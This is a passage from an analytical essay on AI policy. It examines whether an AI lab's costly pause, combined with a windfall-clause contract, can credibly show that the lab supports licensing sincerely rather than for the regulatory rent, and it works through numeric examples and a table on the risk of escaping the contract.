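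This binds the lab more firmly than any position on legislation could, because the recipient could sue. O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether a company could still get out of it by moving its profits to a subsidiary, paying them to shareholders first or selling its technology to a company that hasn't signed. They answer that the contract can cover subsidiaries, that American law requires a company to account for its debts before paying dividends, and that the price of the technology would itself count as profit. They concede that other ways out probably remain.

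Renegotiation is one of them. The report cites OpenAI's cap on investors' returns as a precedent for the clause, but OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A charity that depended on a lab's donations might likewise agree to easier terms, so the lab would be more convincing if it chose a recipient with no reason to do it favours.

### The advantage of size

Critics can reply that large companies would benefit even if anyone could get a licence, companies remained fully liable and states could regulate as strictly as they liked. Suppose compliance costs every company $200 million a year. That is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 40 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The smaller company may give up even though it could have got a licence.

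This seems right, and no lab can remove the advantage entirely through careful wording. But a lab only has to reduce R below the cost of a pause it can afford. Companies that can't afford $200 million a year would mostly have taken little business from the leaders. If their absence adds $5 billion a year to the licensed companies' profits, and the other inputs match the low estimate, one lab's share is worth $6 billion in total. A pause that made the law 20 percentage points more likely would then earn the lab an expected $1.2 billion. Anthropic's six-week delay would have cost more than that, at a rough guess $2 billion.

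The reply is weaker if one of the excluded companies would have become a serious rival. Anthropic, for example, was a small company in 2022. But a lab can't know which start-up will become a serious rival, so it has to estimate its rent by averaging over many companies, most of which would have failed anyway.

### The example with a smaller rent

In the earlier example with a $50 billion rent, the safety value was $20 billion and the lab could afford a pause costing up to $40 billion, so no affordable pause could distinguish a sincere lab from a cynical one. Suppose licensing would be worth $250 billion to the lab, and a pause would raise the chance of licensing from almost nothing to 20 percent. Before pausing, the lab signs a contract that gives away 80 percent of the gain, which cuts R from $50 billion to $10 billion.

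Without the contract, a $15 billion pause would have left a cynical lab $35 billion better off. With the contract, the same pause leaves it $5 billion worse off. A sincere lab also loses $5 billion, but it goes ahead because it values the added safety at $20 billion. A sincere lab would now accept any pause that costs more than $10 billion and no more than $30 billion, while a cynical lab would not, and the sincere lab can afford any pause in that range.

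Losing the other $40 billion may not hurt the sincere lab much, because cynical imitators could have reduced its reward to just the $20 billion of safety value. With the contract, a pause costing slightly over $10 billion leaves the lab almost as well off and shows everyone that it is sincere.

This works only if the contract holds. Suppose a cynical lab would look for a way out and a sincere one wouldn't.

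| Chance that a cynical lab escapes the contract | Rent a cynical lab can expect | Costs at which only a sincere lab would pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $10–30 billion |
| 25% | $20 billion | $20–30 billion |
| 50% | $30 billion | None |

If a cynical lab has an even chance of escaping, a sincere lab can't use the contract to prove its sincerity, because it won't pay more than $30 billion.

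The lab also has to sign early. If licensing already had a 15 percent chance of passing without a pause, the contract would give away $30 billion that the lab could have expected without pausing. That would cancel out the remaining $10 billion of rent and the $20 billion of safety value, so even a sincere lab would have no reason to sign and pause. With a 4 percent chance, the contract would give away only $8 billion, and pauses costing between $2 billion and $22 billion would separate the two labs. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that companies will become less willing to sign a windfall clause once they can see the windfall coming. An early promise is less expensive for the lab, but it can still work if it reliably removes the reward for pausing.
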